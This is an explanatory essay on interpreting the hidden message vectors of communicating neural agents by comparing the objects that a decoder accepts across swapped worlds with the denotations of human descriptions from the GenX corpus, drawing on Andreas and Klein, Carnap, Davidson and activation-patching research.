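# Interpreting the hidden vectors of communicating agents by pairing them with descriptions of the same denotation

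## Reference games, message vectors and denotation

Neural networks that learn to solve a task together often exchange information as vectors, or lists of numbers. Training shapes these vectors, and nobody decides what any one number stands for, so they work as messages without any record of what they mean. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, proposed interpreting a vector by looking for a phrase that people have used and checking whether the phrase and the vector single out the same objects in many different scenes.

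Andreas and Klein worked with two small networks and a simple game, but the same problem now arises in much larger systems. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes agents built on large language models in which one agent passes another its hidden states, the numbers inside the network, instead of text. *Beyond tokens* (2026) defines such "latent communication" as communication without words, in which the receiver uses the sender's internal numbers directly in its own computation.

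### One scene, three readings

In a reference game, a speaker has to tell a listener which objects in a shared scene are the targets. The scene, which Andreas and Klein call a world, holds between one and twenty objects, each with attributes such as colour and shape, and any selection of them can be the targets. Both players know the world, but only the speaker knows the targets, so the listener has to recover them from the message. People can play this game by typing phrases like "everything but the blue shapes", which are called referring expressions.

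Two networks can also play this game. The encoder, as the speaker, takes the objects and the target markings as input and outputs a message vector of 64 numbers. The decoder, as the listener, takes the vector and the objects and classifies each object as a target or not. Training rewards the pair for correct decisions, and by the end they make almost no mistakes.

Suppose a world contains a red circle, a blue square and a red triangle, in that order, and the targets are the circle and the triangle. The decoder marks exactly those two. It is tempting to conclude that the vector means "red". But "not blue" would have worked just as well, and so would "the first and third objects". Only other scenes can separate the three:

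| Description | Red circle, blue square, red triangle | Blue circle, red triangle, blue square | Green circle, red square, blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | first, third | second | second |
| "not blue" | first, third | second | first, second |
| "the first and third objects" | first, third | first, third | first, third |

We can use the second scene to confirm or rule out the positional reading, but to distinguish "red" from "not blue" we need to add an object of a third colour, such as green.

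A single scene is not enough to tell many descriptions apart. Three objects allow only eight target sets, including the empty one, so at least two of any nine descriptions must pick out the same set. Three scenes of three objects allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, and each further scene multiplies the number by eight.

### Why a high score settles little

Andreas and Klein make the same point about players in general. Any two players who solve the game perfectly will choose the same objects in the original scene, whatever their messages mean. High accuracy therefore shows only that the vector carries enough information for this decoder to find these targets. Many different codes could do that, so the messages still need to be interpreted.

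*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same intersection. The cars could transmit their exact coordinates at every step, or only signal when they enter and leave the intersection. Either code prevents a crash, so an observer cannot tell from the lack of crashes which one the cars are using.

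A person could make sense of both of those codes, but not of some others. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, trained a speaker to point a listener to one of two pictures, and in one version they allowed it only two symbols. No two English words could separate every possible pair of pictures, yet the networks came close to solving the game. The researchers inspected the speaker's weights and found that the networks were "in a sense 'cheating'", because the choice of symbol depended on which picture had the higher value on some low-level feature. The same symbol could therefore refer to a picture in one pair and, when that picture appeared in another pair, refer to the other picture instead. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, at most 5 per cent of the symbols in use showed this inconsistency.

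In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt a game from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), a variation on the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis analysed in 1969. Speaker and listener get the same two photographs, the speaker sends one symbol, and the listener guesses the target. After training on photographs of things like beavers and bayonets, the networks scored 100 per cent on new photographs. They still scored 95 per cent when Bouchacourt and Baroni fed them random noise, against 50 per cent for guessing, so the symbols did not mean things like "beaver". When the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases, which suggests that the symbols encoded a comparison between the two inputs rather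 than a lasting property of either. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes this as unsurprising, since a short code computed from the raw pixels is an easy way to win.

The objects in Andreas and Klein's game are lists of attributes, so the agents cannot exploit pixels, but a message could still mean either "red" or "not blue".

### Extension and intension

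Philosophers of language describe what the table shows using the terms "extension" and "intension". The extension of an expression is whatever it applies to in the actual world, and its intension is, roughly, its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* illustrates the difference with "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to the same creatures in the actual world but could apply to different ones in another. On the approach it traces to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, an intension is an assignment that fixes what the expression would apply to in every possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes David Lewis's name for such assignments, "extension-determining functions".

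Much the same applies in the reference game. A phrase's denotation in a given world is its extension there, the set of objects it picks out. Its intension is the rule that maps any world to a set of objects. Each row of the table above is a small part of such a rule.

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, argued that linguists can test hypotheses about a word's intension by asking a speaker about possible cases as well as actual ones. He imagined two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One enters *Pferd* in the dictionary as "horse", the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, Karl's responses to actual animals cannot decide between the entries. But a linguist can describe a horse with a single horn on its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether the word would apply. Karl's reply is evidence for one entry and against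 the other, which makes the choice of an intension an empirical hypothesis. Carnap was writing against philosophers, Quine above all, who held that once the extension is settled, the choice of intension is a matter of the linguist's preference.

Carnap then replaced Karl with a robot that closely resembles a decoder. The robot takes in a predicate together with either an object or a description of one, and it answers yes or no, or abstains. Carnap saw two ways to work out what a predicate means for the robot. An investigator can present cases and record the answers, or can study the blueprint and calculate what the answers would be. He thought the blueprint more powerful because it can yield a general answer, while trials yield one case at a time. Andreas and Klein use trials. They have the full blueprint of their decoder, including every weight, but a message of 64 numbers and a trained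 network are hard to analyze by the sort of calculation Carnap had in mind, and running the decoder on another scene takes almost no compute.

They instead cite Davidson (1967), who argued in *Truth and Meaning* that one way to give the meaning of a sentence is to give its truth conditions, the conditions under which it is true. For a referring expression, these are the conditions an object has to meet for the expression to be true of it. Davidson also saw that "snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both happen to be true, yet this doesn't explain what "snow is white" means. He replied that a theory of meaning has to get every sentence of the language right, based on how the sentences are built, and a theory that relied on accidental pairings like snow and grass would be unlikely to do that.

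A match in one scene of a reference game is an accident, like the match in truth value between "snow is white" and "grass is green". Carnap's remedy, which is to keep the expression and vary the world, works at once. Davidson's is not much help with a single unknown vector, because nobody knows at the outset what its parts are or whether it has any. His demand about structure becomes relevant later, when Andreas and Klein ask whether the vector for a negated description relates in a regular way to the vector for the plain one.

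Varying the world, even across many scenes, cannot distinguish descriptions that pick out the same objects in every possible world. "Not the red squares" and "not red or not square", an example from the slides of Andreas and Klein's talk, are two such descriptions, so a vector that matches one matches both. The encyclopedia has a similar pair in "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle", which differ in meaning but always apply to the same things. Comparing denotations can therefore establish at most what a vector picks out, and the interpreter still chooses the wording.

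### The method in outline

The method compares a human description, *e*, with the encoder's vector, *f*, for the same world. It evaluates the description in many other worlds and records which objects the description picks out in each. It then gives the decoder the unchanged vector with each of those worlds and records which objects the decoder accepts. These records are the denotation tables rep(*e*) and rep(*f*). If they match, the description serves as a denotational certificate, which is plain-language evidence of what the vector means. The human descriptions come from GenX, a corpus that also supplies a computable formula for each phrase. On Andreas and Klein's test scenes, the descriptions and the vectors agreed on about nine in ten decisions about single objects. Given certified vectors for "red" and "not red", and for many other pairs like them, one can look for a single operation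 that turns the first of each pair into the second.

### Language as supervision and language as a probe

This procedure uses human language only after training, and the evidence depends on that. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni instead used language during training. In one of their experiments, the speaker network switched at random between playing the game and giving pictures their conventional names from a list of 100. Both tasks shared part of the network, and the researchers hoped that the names would carry over into the game.

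When the target belonged to one of the named categories, the speaker sent the symbol for its correct name in 47 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent by chance. The researchers then trained a speaker in the same way, but with a game on other pictures, few of which showed any of the named categories. Human volunteers who were given this speaker's words picked the right picture 68 per cent of the time. In one case, the speaker's word for a stretch of sea was "dolphin", and all ten people who rated that pair chose correctly.

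This approach uses language as supervision, which is a sensible way to get a code that people can partly follow. But the supervision changes the code, so it cannot show what the networks would have sent each other without it. Andreas and Klein wanted to study that unsupervised code, so they used language as a probe instead. They trained their encoder and decoder on scenes and targets alone, without any English. If a vector behaves like "everything but the squares", the resemblance cannot come from English in the training data. It may still come partly from the game, since people and networks play it over the same objects and attributes.

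### Naming clusters by hand

Before 2017, researchers who wanted to know what such messages meant mostly looked at plots. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) trained simulated cars to pass through a junction without colliding. Each car could observe only the cells right around it, but it could broadcast a vector to all the others. The researchers plotted these vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. Many were close to zero, which suggests that the cars sending them had no information to share. The rest formed clusters. The researchers then ran the simulation with just two cars and recorded both cars' positions whenever one of them braked. Vectors from three of the clusters were associated with particular positions of one car, and with the other car braking where the two might collide.

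That analysis is reasonable, and the braking gives some evidence of what a message does to its receiver. But the analysis is slow, it covers only three clusters, and the interpretation depends on the judgment of whoever looks at the plot.

The weakness is clearer in the picture games. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol that the speaker used for them most often, and compared the groups with 20 ready-made categories such as weapons and mammals. In their best result for the basic game, 46 per cent of the objects belonged to the majority category of their group, 27 percentage points above chance. Where a simpler speaker used only two symbols, they cautiously interpreted the split as living versus non-living things. The experiment with noise, two years later, used the more elaborate of the two speakers, so it does not directly refute that interpretation. But it shows that symbols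 can match human categories better than chance even when the networks succeed without using any categories.

*HyLaT* (2026), which describes a system in which language-model agents exchange both text and hidden vectors, still includes the same kind of two-dimensional projection plot. It also analyzes which earlier vectors each agent attends to, but warns that attention patterns "alone do not represent causal explanations".

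Andreas, Dragan and Klein called the earlier analyses largely ad hoc. Researchers had clustered the situations in which agents sent similar messages, then tried to give each cluster a meaning by hand. Such a name describes when a message occurs, and several names, such as "red" and "not blue", may fit the same situations. Andreas, Dragan and Klein proposed instead that a vector and a phrase mean the same if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation, which a computer can check. Andreas and Klein also matched vectors to phrases, but they replaced the beliefs with sets of objects. Sets are easier to compute and compare, provided that somebody has first turned the phrases into sets.

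## Turning human descriptions into sets of objects

FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013) had done most of that work four years earlier, for a different purpose, in *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation*. They wanted a program that could describe a set of objects as variedly as people do, so they built GenX, a dataset with many human descriptions of the same targets, each in a form that a computer could evaluate.

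### Collecting the phrases

GenX starts from 118 photographs of toys and blocks. The researchers made 269 scenes by circling different objects in the same photograph. They showed these scenes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to imagine instructing a robot and complete the sentence "Please pick up" with a phrase for the circled objects. Each scene received 20 phrases, for a total of 5,380.

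A formula cannot be checked against a photograph directly, so each scene is also represented as a list of objects with attribute values. There are 33 possible values: seven colours, nine shapes such as cube and sphere, sixteen types such as broccoli and apple, and a general value, "object", which applies to every object and covers words like "toy" and "item".

These values leave out size and position. One worker typed "the bright orange object on the right", and the labelled file has a placeholder instead of a formula for it. A cleaned version of the file omits the phrase. The formula for "the little orange square" treats "little" as another word for "object", so the phrase means the same as "the orange square".

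Andreas and Klein report that the corpus has 4,170 phrases with formulas, for 273 instances of the game, while FitzGerald and colleagues report 3,938 labelled phrases and 269 scenes. Andreas and Klein do not explain the difference.

### From a phrase to a formula

The formulas use the notation of lambda calculus. The expression λx.red(x) is a test that takes x and returns true if x is red. In FitzGerald and colleagues' version, x stands for a set of objects rather than a single object, and red(x) is true if every member of the set is red. Other tests apply to the set as a whole, such as sg(x), for singular, which is true if the set has exactly one member, and plu(x), for plural, which is true if it has two or more. "Cubes" becomes λx.cube(x) ∧ plu(x), where ∧ means "and".

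The determiner then selects a set. "The", written ι, returns the largest set that passes the test. "Every" gathers all single objects that pass, and "a" picks one of them. "Except" subtracts one set from another, so "all blocks except the green cube" is the set of all blocks minus the set containing the green cube.

This machinery was introduced because earlier systems gave "the red cube" and "the red cubes" the same formula.

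The researchers labelled ten scenes by hand to get started, another 20 for development and 43 that they held out for testing. They labelled the other 196 scenes with a semantic parser, a program that converts sentences into formulas, trained on the first ten scenes and a hand-made dictionary. On the development scenes, about 95 per cent of the formulas the parser produced were correct (its precision), and it found the right formula for about 70 per cent of the phrases (its recall). The researchers kept a scene only if the parser had handled at least 15 of its 20 phrases. That left 141 scenes with 2,587 phrases, about two thirds of all the labelled phrases in the corpus.

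### How far the formulas can stand in for the speakers

The phrases come with formulas, so Andreas and Klein say they "treat language and logic interchangeably". This is mostly reasonable, but it makes the formulas the ground truth, and they have flaws of their own.

The agreement of about nine in ten on single objects does not depend on the parser, because Andreas and Klein's published code takes its test phrases from the held-out file, which people labelled. The training phrases, where Andreas and Klein later look for pairs like "red" and "not red", depend heavily on the parser. These phrases also lean towards conventional wording, because the 55 scenes the parser handled worst are missing.

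The hand-made labels involve some interpretation too. In one scene, the target was an orange cube. One worker called it "the yellow cube" and another called it "the orange triangle", but the annotators gave both phrases the formula for "the orange cube". In another scene, they gave "the rectangular yellow object" a formula that describes a yellow arch. The annotators evidently looked at the target and corrected the speaker. That suited a project about phrases that name their targets correctly, but as a result a formula sometimes represents what the speaker should have typed.

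Better labelling would not fix another problem: the Mechanical Turk workers described only their own scenes, and nobody asked them what the same phrases would pick out elsewhere. Carnap's linguist could check this with Karl by showing him a new animal and asking whether the word applied. For the workers' phrases, the set of objects in every other world comes from the formula rather than from the speaker's judgment.

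### What the code removes

Before evaluating a formula, Andreas and Klein's code simplifies it. The file load.py contains a function that works through the formula and makes these changes:

| Part of the formula | Example | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners | "the", "every", "a" | removed |
| Singular and plural | "cube", "cubes" | both "cube" |
| Cardinality | "the two cubes" | "cube" |
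| General words for objects | "toy", "item" | removed |
| Union of two sets | "the cubes and the rectangle" | "cube or rectangle" |
| Difference of two sets | "the green objects except the triangle" | "green and not triangle" |

The remaining expression combines attribute values with "and", "or" and "not". "The red cube", "the red cubes" and "the two red cubes" all become "red and cube", a conflation that FitzGerald and colleagues had set out to avoid.

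The trade-off makes sense for Andreas and Klein's purpose, however. Somebody who wrote "the red cube" was looking at one red cube, but the comparison has to evaluate that description in worlds with five red cubes or none. Their decoder also classifies each object separately, without access to the others, so it could not apply "exactly two" even if the vector contained that information.

The treatment of equality is harder to defend. Some formulas express "is a bridge" by equating the object with a bridge, and the code keeps only the first of the two terms, so the result depends on their order. In the formula for "the yellow toy shaped like a bridge", the bridge comes first, and the code correctly produces "yellow and arch". In the formula for "yellow one that is not a cylinder", the variable x comes first, so the code keeps x, which has no content, and drops the cylinder. The "not" then has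 nothing to apply to and disappears too, leaving only "yellow".

This looks like an oversight, and it can change which objects a phrase picks out even in its own scene. One worker described a set of targets as "Everything that is not blue or a wedge". FitzGerald and colleagues print its formula with the variable first, and the code would reduce a formula in that order to "not blue", which wrongly includes the brown wedge. The code would remove all the content of another phrase for the same scene, "Everything that is not a brown or blue toy", and skip it with a warning.

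### One phrase in two worlds

Take a phrase from the corpus, "all of the green objects except the triangle". In the notation above, its full formula is:

ι(λx.green(x) ∧ object(x) ∧ plu(x)) \ ι(λx.triangle(x) ∧ sg(x))

The backslash stands for set difference. After simplification, only "green and not triangle" is left. A second file, logic.py, evaluates this on one object at a time. For an attribute such as "green", it checks whether the object has that attribute. "Not" reverses the answer, "and" requires every part to be true, and "or" requires at least one. Here is the result for two invented worlds of four objects each:

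| World | Object | Green | Triangle | Green and not triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green cube | yes | no | **yes** |
| 1 | green triangle | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | red cube | no | no | no |
| 1 | green sphere | yes | no | **yes** |
| 2 | green triangle | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | green triangle | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yellow triangle | no | yes | no |
| 2 | green arch | yes | no | **yes** |

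The phrase denotes the green cube and the green sphere in the first world, and the green arch in the second. The full formula would have failed in the second world, because "the triangle" requires exactly one triangle and there are three. The simplified formula returns a set in every world, though the set may be empty. Each set is one entry in the denotation table rep(*e*).

### Twenty speakers, one formula

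Each scene has up to 20 formulas, one for each phrase, and the speakers often disagree. Some of the disagreement is only about words. In one GenX scene, four of the eleven objects are targets, and the 20 phrases describe them as follows:

| Colour in the phrase | Number of phrases |
|---|---|
| black | 10 |
| brown | 5 |
| purple | 2 |
| blue | 1 |
| "gray or black" | 1 |
| "black or brown" | 1 |

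The workers were presumably looking at the same dark toys and using different names for them. Most of this disagreement is lost in the formulas, which have only seven colours. In a scene that FitzGerald and colleagues print in full, "black", "purple" and "brown" all become brown. In the labelled files, beige, tan and peach likewise become orange. This helps if the aim is to recover what people were pointing at, but "brown" in a formula then names a category that includes things half the speakers in that scene would call black.

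People also differ in how much they mention, and the formulas preserve these differences. In another scene, the target is a single orange arch. Eleven of the 20 formulas amount to "orange and arch", seven to "orange" and two to "arch". All 20 are correct in that scene, but in a world containing an orange cube and a blue arch, "orange and arch" picks out nothing, "orange" picks out the cube, and "arch" picks out the arch.

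Finally, people choose different strategies. The scene printed in full has eleven different formulas for its 20 phrases, many of which simplification merges. Ignoring the order of the colours, seven phrases then list the colours of the targets, "yellow or orange or red or green", and seven exclude the other colours, "not (brown or blue)". Since the corpus has seven colours, these two formulas differ only on objects of the one colour that neither mentions. Three more phrases exclude blue things and brown triangles, so they would include a brown cube, which both larger groups would exclude.

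Andreas and Klein use the most frequent formula as the single human interpretation of each scene. This formula is unlikely to be a labelling error or one worker's odd phrasing. Choosing by frequency also fixes the prediction before anyone looks at the vector. If the researchers could pick whichever of the 20 formulas best fitted the vector, they would find more agreement, but some of it would come from having 20 chances to find a match.

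The drawback is that the most frequent formula may represent only a modest share of the speakers. In the printed scene, two formulas tie with about a third of the phrases each, so one would have to be chosen. If the vector for the orange arch behaved exactly like "orange", the comparison would count it as departing from the human interpretation, even though seven of the 20 people had described the target that way.

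## Using the decoder to find what a vector picks out

A short program can find the set of objects that a formula such as "green and not triangle" picks out in any world by testing the formula on each object in turn. A message vector has no formula, so Andreas and Klein instead use the decoder, the network that has learned to act on the vector, to test each object.

### The two networks

The encoder is a recurrent network with a single layer of gated recurrent units (GRUs). It reads its input step by step and keeps a running summary, with learned gates controlling how much of the old summary each step overwrites. Because the encoder reads the whole world, the message vector can carry information about any object in that world, whether or not the object is a target.

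The decoder is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add an offset and apply a simple nonlinear function. It judges each object separately, so its input is the vector plus the features of one object. Andreas and Klein's published code can represent an object as a list of zeros and ones with one entry per attribute value, so that a red cube has a one for "red" and a one for "cube".

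Andreas and Klein trained the two networks together on randomly generated scenes and target sets of the same form as those in GenX. GenX has only a few hundred scenes, but a generator can produce as many as needed. During training, the decoder always classified the objects in the scene the encoder had just read, so no vector was evaluated on a different scene.

### Keeping the vector and replacing the world

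Write D(*f*, *x*) = 1 if the decoder accepts object *x* when given vector *f*, and 0 if it rejects it. The denotation of *f* in a world *W* is then the set of accepted objects:

⟦*f*⟧_W = { *x* in *W* : D(*f*, *x*) = 1 }

Under this definition, *W* can be a different world from the one the encoder read when it produced *f*. So Andreas and Klein run the encoder once, keep the vector, and give the decoder the objects of other worlds in the GenX data. The GenX scene file lists six to fourteen objects per scene. The sets that the decoder accepts make up the denotation table rep(*f*).

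The slides for Andreas and Klein's talk compare a vector with two candidate descriptions, "everything but squares" and "not the blue squares". The invented case here uses those two and adds a third, "not blue". The encoder has produced the vector for the home world, where the targets are the red circle and the green triangle.

| World | Object | Decoder accepts | "everything but squares" | "not blue" | "not the blue squares" |
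|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | blue square | no | no | no | no |
| Home | red circle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Home | green triangle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | red square | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| 2 | blue circle | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 2 | green triangle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | blue square | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yellow square | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| 3 | blue triangle | yes | yes | **no** | yes |

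All three descriptions fit the home world. The red square in the second world rules out "everything but squares", and the blue circle rules out "not blue". The third world confirms both results, and only the description "not the blue squares" matches the decoder in all three worlds.

### The same numbers under another decoder

Strictly speaking, a vector's denotation depends on both the vector and the decoder that reads it. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and a decoder adds the first if an object is red, adds the second if it is square, and accepts any object with a total above zero. The vector (2, −1) gives a red circle 2, a red square 1, a blue square −1 and a blue circle 0, so it picks out the red objects. The vector (−1, 2) gives the same four objects −1, 1, 2 and 0, so it picks out the squares.

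A second decoder could use the two numbers in the opposite order. Given (−1, 2), it would compute the same totals that the first decoder computed from (2, −1), so it would accept the red objects. The pair (−1, 2) therefore means "square" with the first decoder and "red" with the second.

The general version replaces the swap with any invertible matrix *A*, that is, any linear mixing of the 64 numbers that a second matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Change the encoder so that it sends *f*′ = *Af* instead of *f*. Change the decoder so that it undoes *A* before doing anything else:

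D′(*g*, *x*) = D(*A*⁻¹*g*, *x*)

Putting the new vector into the new decoder gives

D′(*f*′, *x*) = D(*A*⁻¹*Af*, *x*) = D(*f*, *x*)

This holds for every object, so it holds for every world and every denotation table. The new decoder does not need an extra layer, because the old decoder's first layer multiplies the vector by some matrix *M*, and the new one can multiply by *MA*⁻¹ instead. Both pairs of networks make the same decisions and therefore get the same score in the game, so the score is no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other.

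Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made this change to trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, a standard measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, shifted by 0.13 on average. A vector's ten nearest neighbours also changed. Of the vectors on either the old or the new list, 72 per cent were on both. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites earlier results consistent with this, including one that training may determine a network's representations only up to an invertible linear map.

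This counts against reading meaning directly from the numbers. "The seventh number is high for red things" may be true of one pair of networks and false of another pair that plays identically. Distances between vectors, clusters in a plot, and any matrix that turns the vector for "red" into the vector for "not red" also depend on the coordinates. The denotation table does not depend on them, as long as each vector is used with its own decoder.

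For a related reason, the table misses information that doesn't affect the decoder's decisions. Suppose the first layer's matrix *M* turns some vector *v* into zeros. Then *M*(*f* + *v*) = *Mf*, so adding *v* to the message changes no decision about any object. The encoder could use that direction to store the number of objects in its world, and rep(*f*) would not show it. Leaving the count out is correct if the table is meant to show what the encoder communicates to this decoder. But the message would still contain the count, and another network could learn to extract it.

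### Rules about single objects

Once *f* is fixed, D(*f*, *x*) depends only on the features of *x*. The vector therefore acts as a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting each kind of object, just as a simplified formula does. Two objects with the same features always get the same decision, and adding or removing other objects doesn't change that decision.

Because the decoder sees one object at a time, a vector cannot have certain meanings. Suppose size were among the features. In a world with objects of sizes 1, 2 and 3, "the two largest" picks out sizes 2 and 3. If an object of size 4 is added, the phrase picks out sizes 3 and 4, so the decoder would have to reject the object of size 2 that it had accepted before, which it cannot do. It also cannot apply "the one left of the cube", since neither the cube nor any position is part of its input. For the same reason, no vector in this game could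 mean "the first and third objects".

People do describe objects by their position relative to another object. For one GenX scene, a worker wrote "all of the blocks to the left of the blue triangle", while others described the same targets as everything except the cylinders and the blue triangle. The encoder receives the whole world as input, so it can identify the targets and send a rule of the second kind. That rule picks out the right objects in this scene, but if the blue triangle were somewhere else, the rule and the first worker's phrase would pick out different objects. If two objects share all their features and only one is a target, no vector can make the decoder classify both correctly.

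A decoder with access to the whole scene could handle "the two largest", and world-swapping would work on it in the same way. The present decoder is simpler to test, however, because it treats a world as a collection of separate test cases. Seven colours and nine shapes make 63 combinations, and running the decoder once on each would reveal the vector's entire rule for objects described by colour and shape. Using worlds from the corpus instead weights the test towards objects that occur together in real scenes, and leaves open how many worlds are enough.

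### Decisions that training never checked

Training evaluated each vector only on the objects in its own world. When the world is swapped, the decoder may have to extrapolate to a combination of vector and object that did not appear in training.

Any two descriptions that fit the home world classify every kind of object in it the same way. If both are rules about single objects, they can differ only on kinds that the home world lacks. In the table above, "everything but squares" fails on the red square and the yellow square, and "not blue" fails on the blue circle and the blue triangle, none of which was in the home world. So all the evidence that separates "red" from "not blue", or any other pair of rival readings, comes from decisions that training never checked for that vector in its own world.

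How serious this is depends on the claim. Running the decoder is enough to establish what it does with this vector when given a yellow square. But the result is weaker evidence that the encoder and decoder had settled on "not the blue squares" as a convention, because the decoder's response might be an accident of how the network generalizes.

The problem is milder because the decoder evaluates each object separately, so an unusual mixture of objects in a swapped world makes no difference. Only the pairing of the vector with a single object can be new, and the ordinary kinds of object appeared many times in training with other vectors.

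Some of those other vectors may have been very similar. Suppose the encoder sends nearly the same vector whenever "red" is the right rule, and the generator draws ten objects per scene evenly from the 63 combinations of colour and shape. After 30 such scenes, the chance that a given combination has never appeared with that vector is (62/63)³⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. The decoder would then have trained on almost every pairing that a swapped world could present. But if the encoder includes details of its own world, so that the vector for "red" differs noticeably between worlds, much less of the decoder's training would be relevant.

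Andreas and Klein's results suggest that the extrapolation is at least orderly, because haphazard decisions on new pairings would have lowered the nine-in-ten agreement with the human formulas. But that figure combines familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, and agreement on the familiar ones is nearly guaranteed.

### Transplanted activations in larger networks

Researchers who study language models use a similar procedure called activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save the activation, or internal vector, at one layer and position. They then run the model on the second prompt, replacing the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes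 the two answers.

World-swapping is the same operation. The encoder and decoder run on a new world, and the message saved from the home world replaces the new one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides an even closer parallel. It studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to predict the next state in a random sequence. Each sequence follows a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The experimenters took a "task vector" that the network had computed from one sequence and inserted it while the network processed another. They compared the resulting predictions with those calculated from the first sequence's table and the second sequence's current state, and concluded that the later layers identify the table from the task vector alone. The task vector corresponds to the message, and the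 current state corresponds to the object.

Patching in a transformer is harder to interpret because information also flows around the replaced component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a component's measured effect includes an interaction with the state of the rest of the network. This interaction can grow with the distance between the two inputs, and it vanishes if the effects add. They ranked the attention heads of language models (components that move information between words) by patching from the first input to the second, then ranked them again by patching in the other direction. For a task in which the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in the smallest GPT-2 model. For a task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.10 in the largest.

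The reference game requires this interaction between the vector and the object. If each contributed a separate amount to the decoder's total, every vector would rank the objects in the same order and could only move the threshold for acceptance, so no two vectors could pick out "red" and "blue". Because a message's effect must depend on the object, one has to run the decoder on many objects to see what the message does.

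A transplanted vector may also carry information about the format or language of the prompts it came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which push a model towards a task in a new prompt. They extracted these vectors from prompts containing examples of the task, such as giving a word's opposite. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. For the same task, a vector from French examples mostly raised the probability of word fragments that begin French answers, and one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

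A message vector could also retain information about the world it was produced in. One can check this by comparing the denotation tables of vectors from several worlds where people used the same description. If the tables differ, something besides the shared description is affecting the decoder.

### Unnatural states, and how to look for them

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention produced internal states unlike those the network reaches by itself. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs, and these can produce the expected answer in a way the network normally never does. The same altered state can look harmless in one context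 and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing interventions across contexts, which a denotation table does by design.

World-swapping avoids the most obvious version of the problem because it uses the encoder's vectors unaltered. But one of Grant and colleagues' arguments still applies. They show that combining some coordinates from one natural state with the rest from another can produce a state outside the natural range, unless the natural states fill a box in which every combination is allowed. The decoder's input is such a combination, with the vector from one world and the object from another, so the swap avoids this objection only if any vector could have occurred with any object.

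In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions had succeeded by the wrong route. They also developed a check that restricts later units to the range they show on natural inputs and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the unmodified models, no successful transplant of a whole activation failed this check, which is reassuring for world-swapping because it also transplants a whole vector. But although the check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-route successes when single units left their natural range, it caught at most 2.6 per cent when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. A new pairing of a familiar vector with a familiar object is much closer to the second case.

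Measuring distance directly is not a reliable substitute. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance from normal ones. This distance accounts for how much normal activations vary in each direction and, unlike cosine similarity, does not change under an invertible change of coordinates. Using it here would mean applying it to a hidden layer of the decoder, where the vector and object have already combined, because the message vector itself is always normal. Even then, a small distance would prove little. When Liu and Chen used Mahalanobis distance to pick out wrong-route successes, its score ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

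Andreas and Klein's networks are small enough for simpler tests. One is to report agreement separately for kinds of object that were in the home world and kinds that were not. If agreement is much lower for the second group, the pooled figure overstates agreement on new kinds of object.

Another test is to freeze the encoder and train several new decoders for it on home worlds only, each from different random starting weights. All of them should learn to solve the game. One can then give them the same vectors in swapped worlds and compare their decisions. If they all accept the yellow square, the encoder's code and the training effectively determine that decision. If half reject it, "not the blue squares" describes how one decoder behaves rather than a meaning the vector would have for any decoder trained to interpret it.

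## Testing whether a vector and a description mean the same

Andreas and Klein treat a description and a vector as equivalent if both give the same set of objects in every world in a series. They get the description's set by evaluating its formula in each world, and the vector's set by running the decoder in each world with the vector held fixed.

### The two tables

Let *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ be worlds sampled from the dataset. The denotation tables are:

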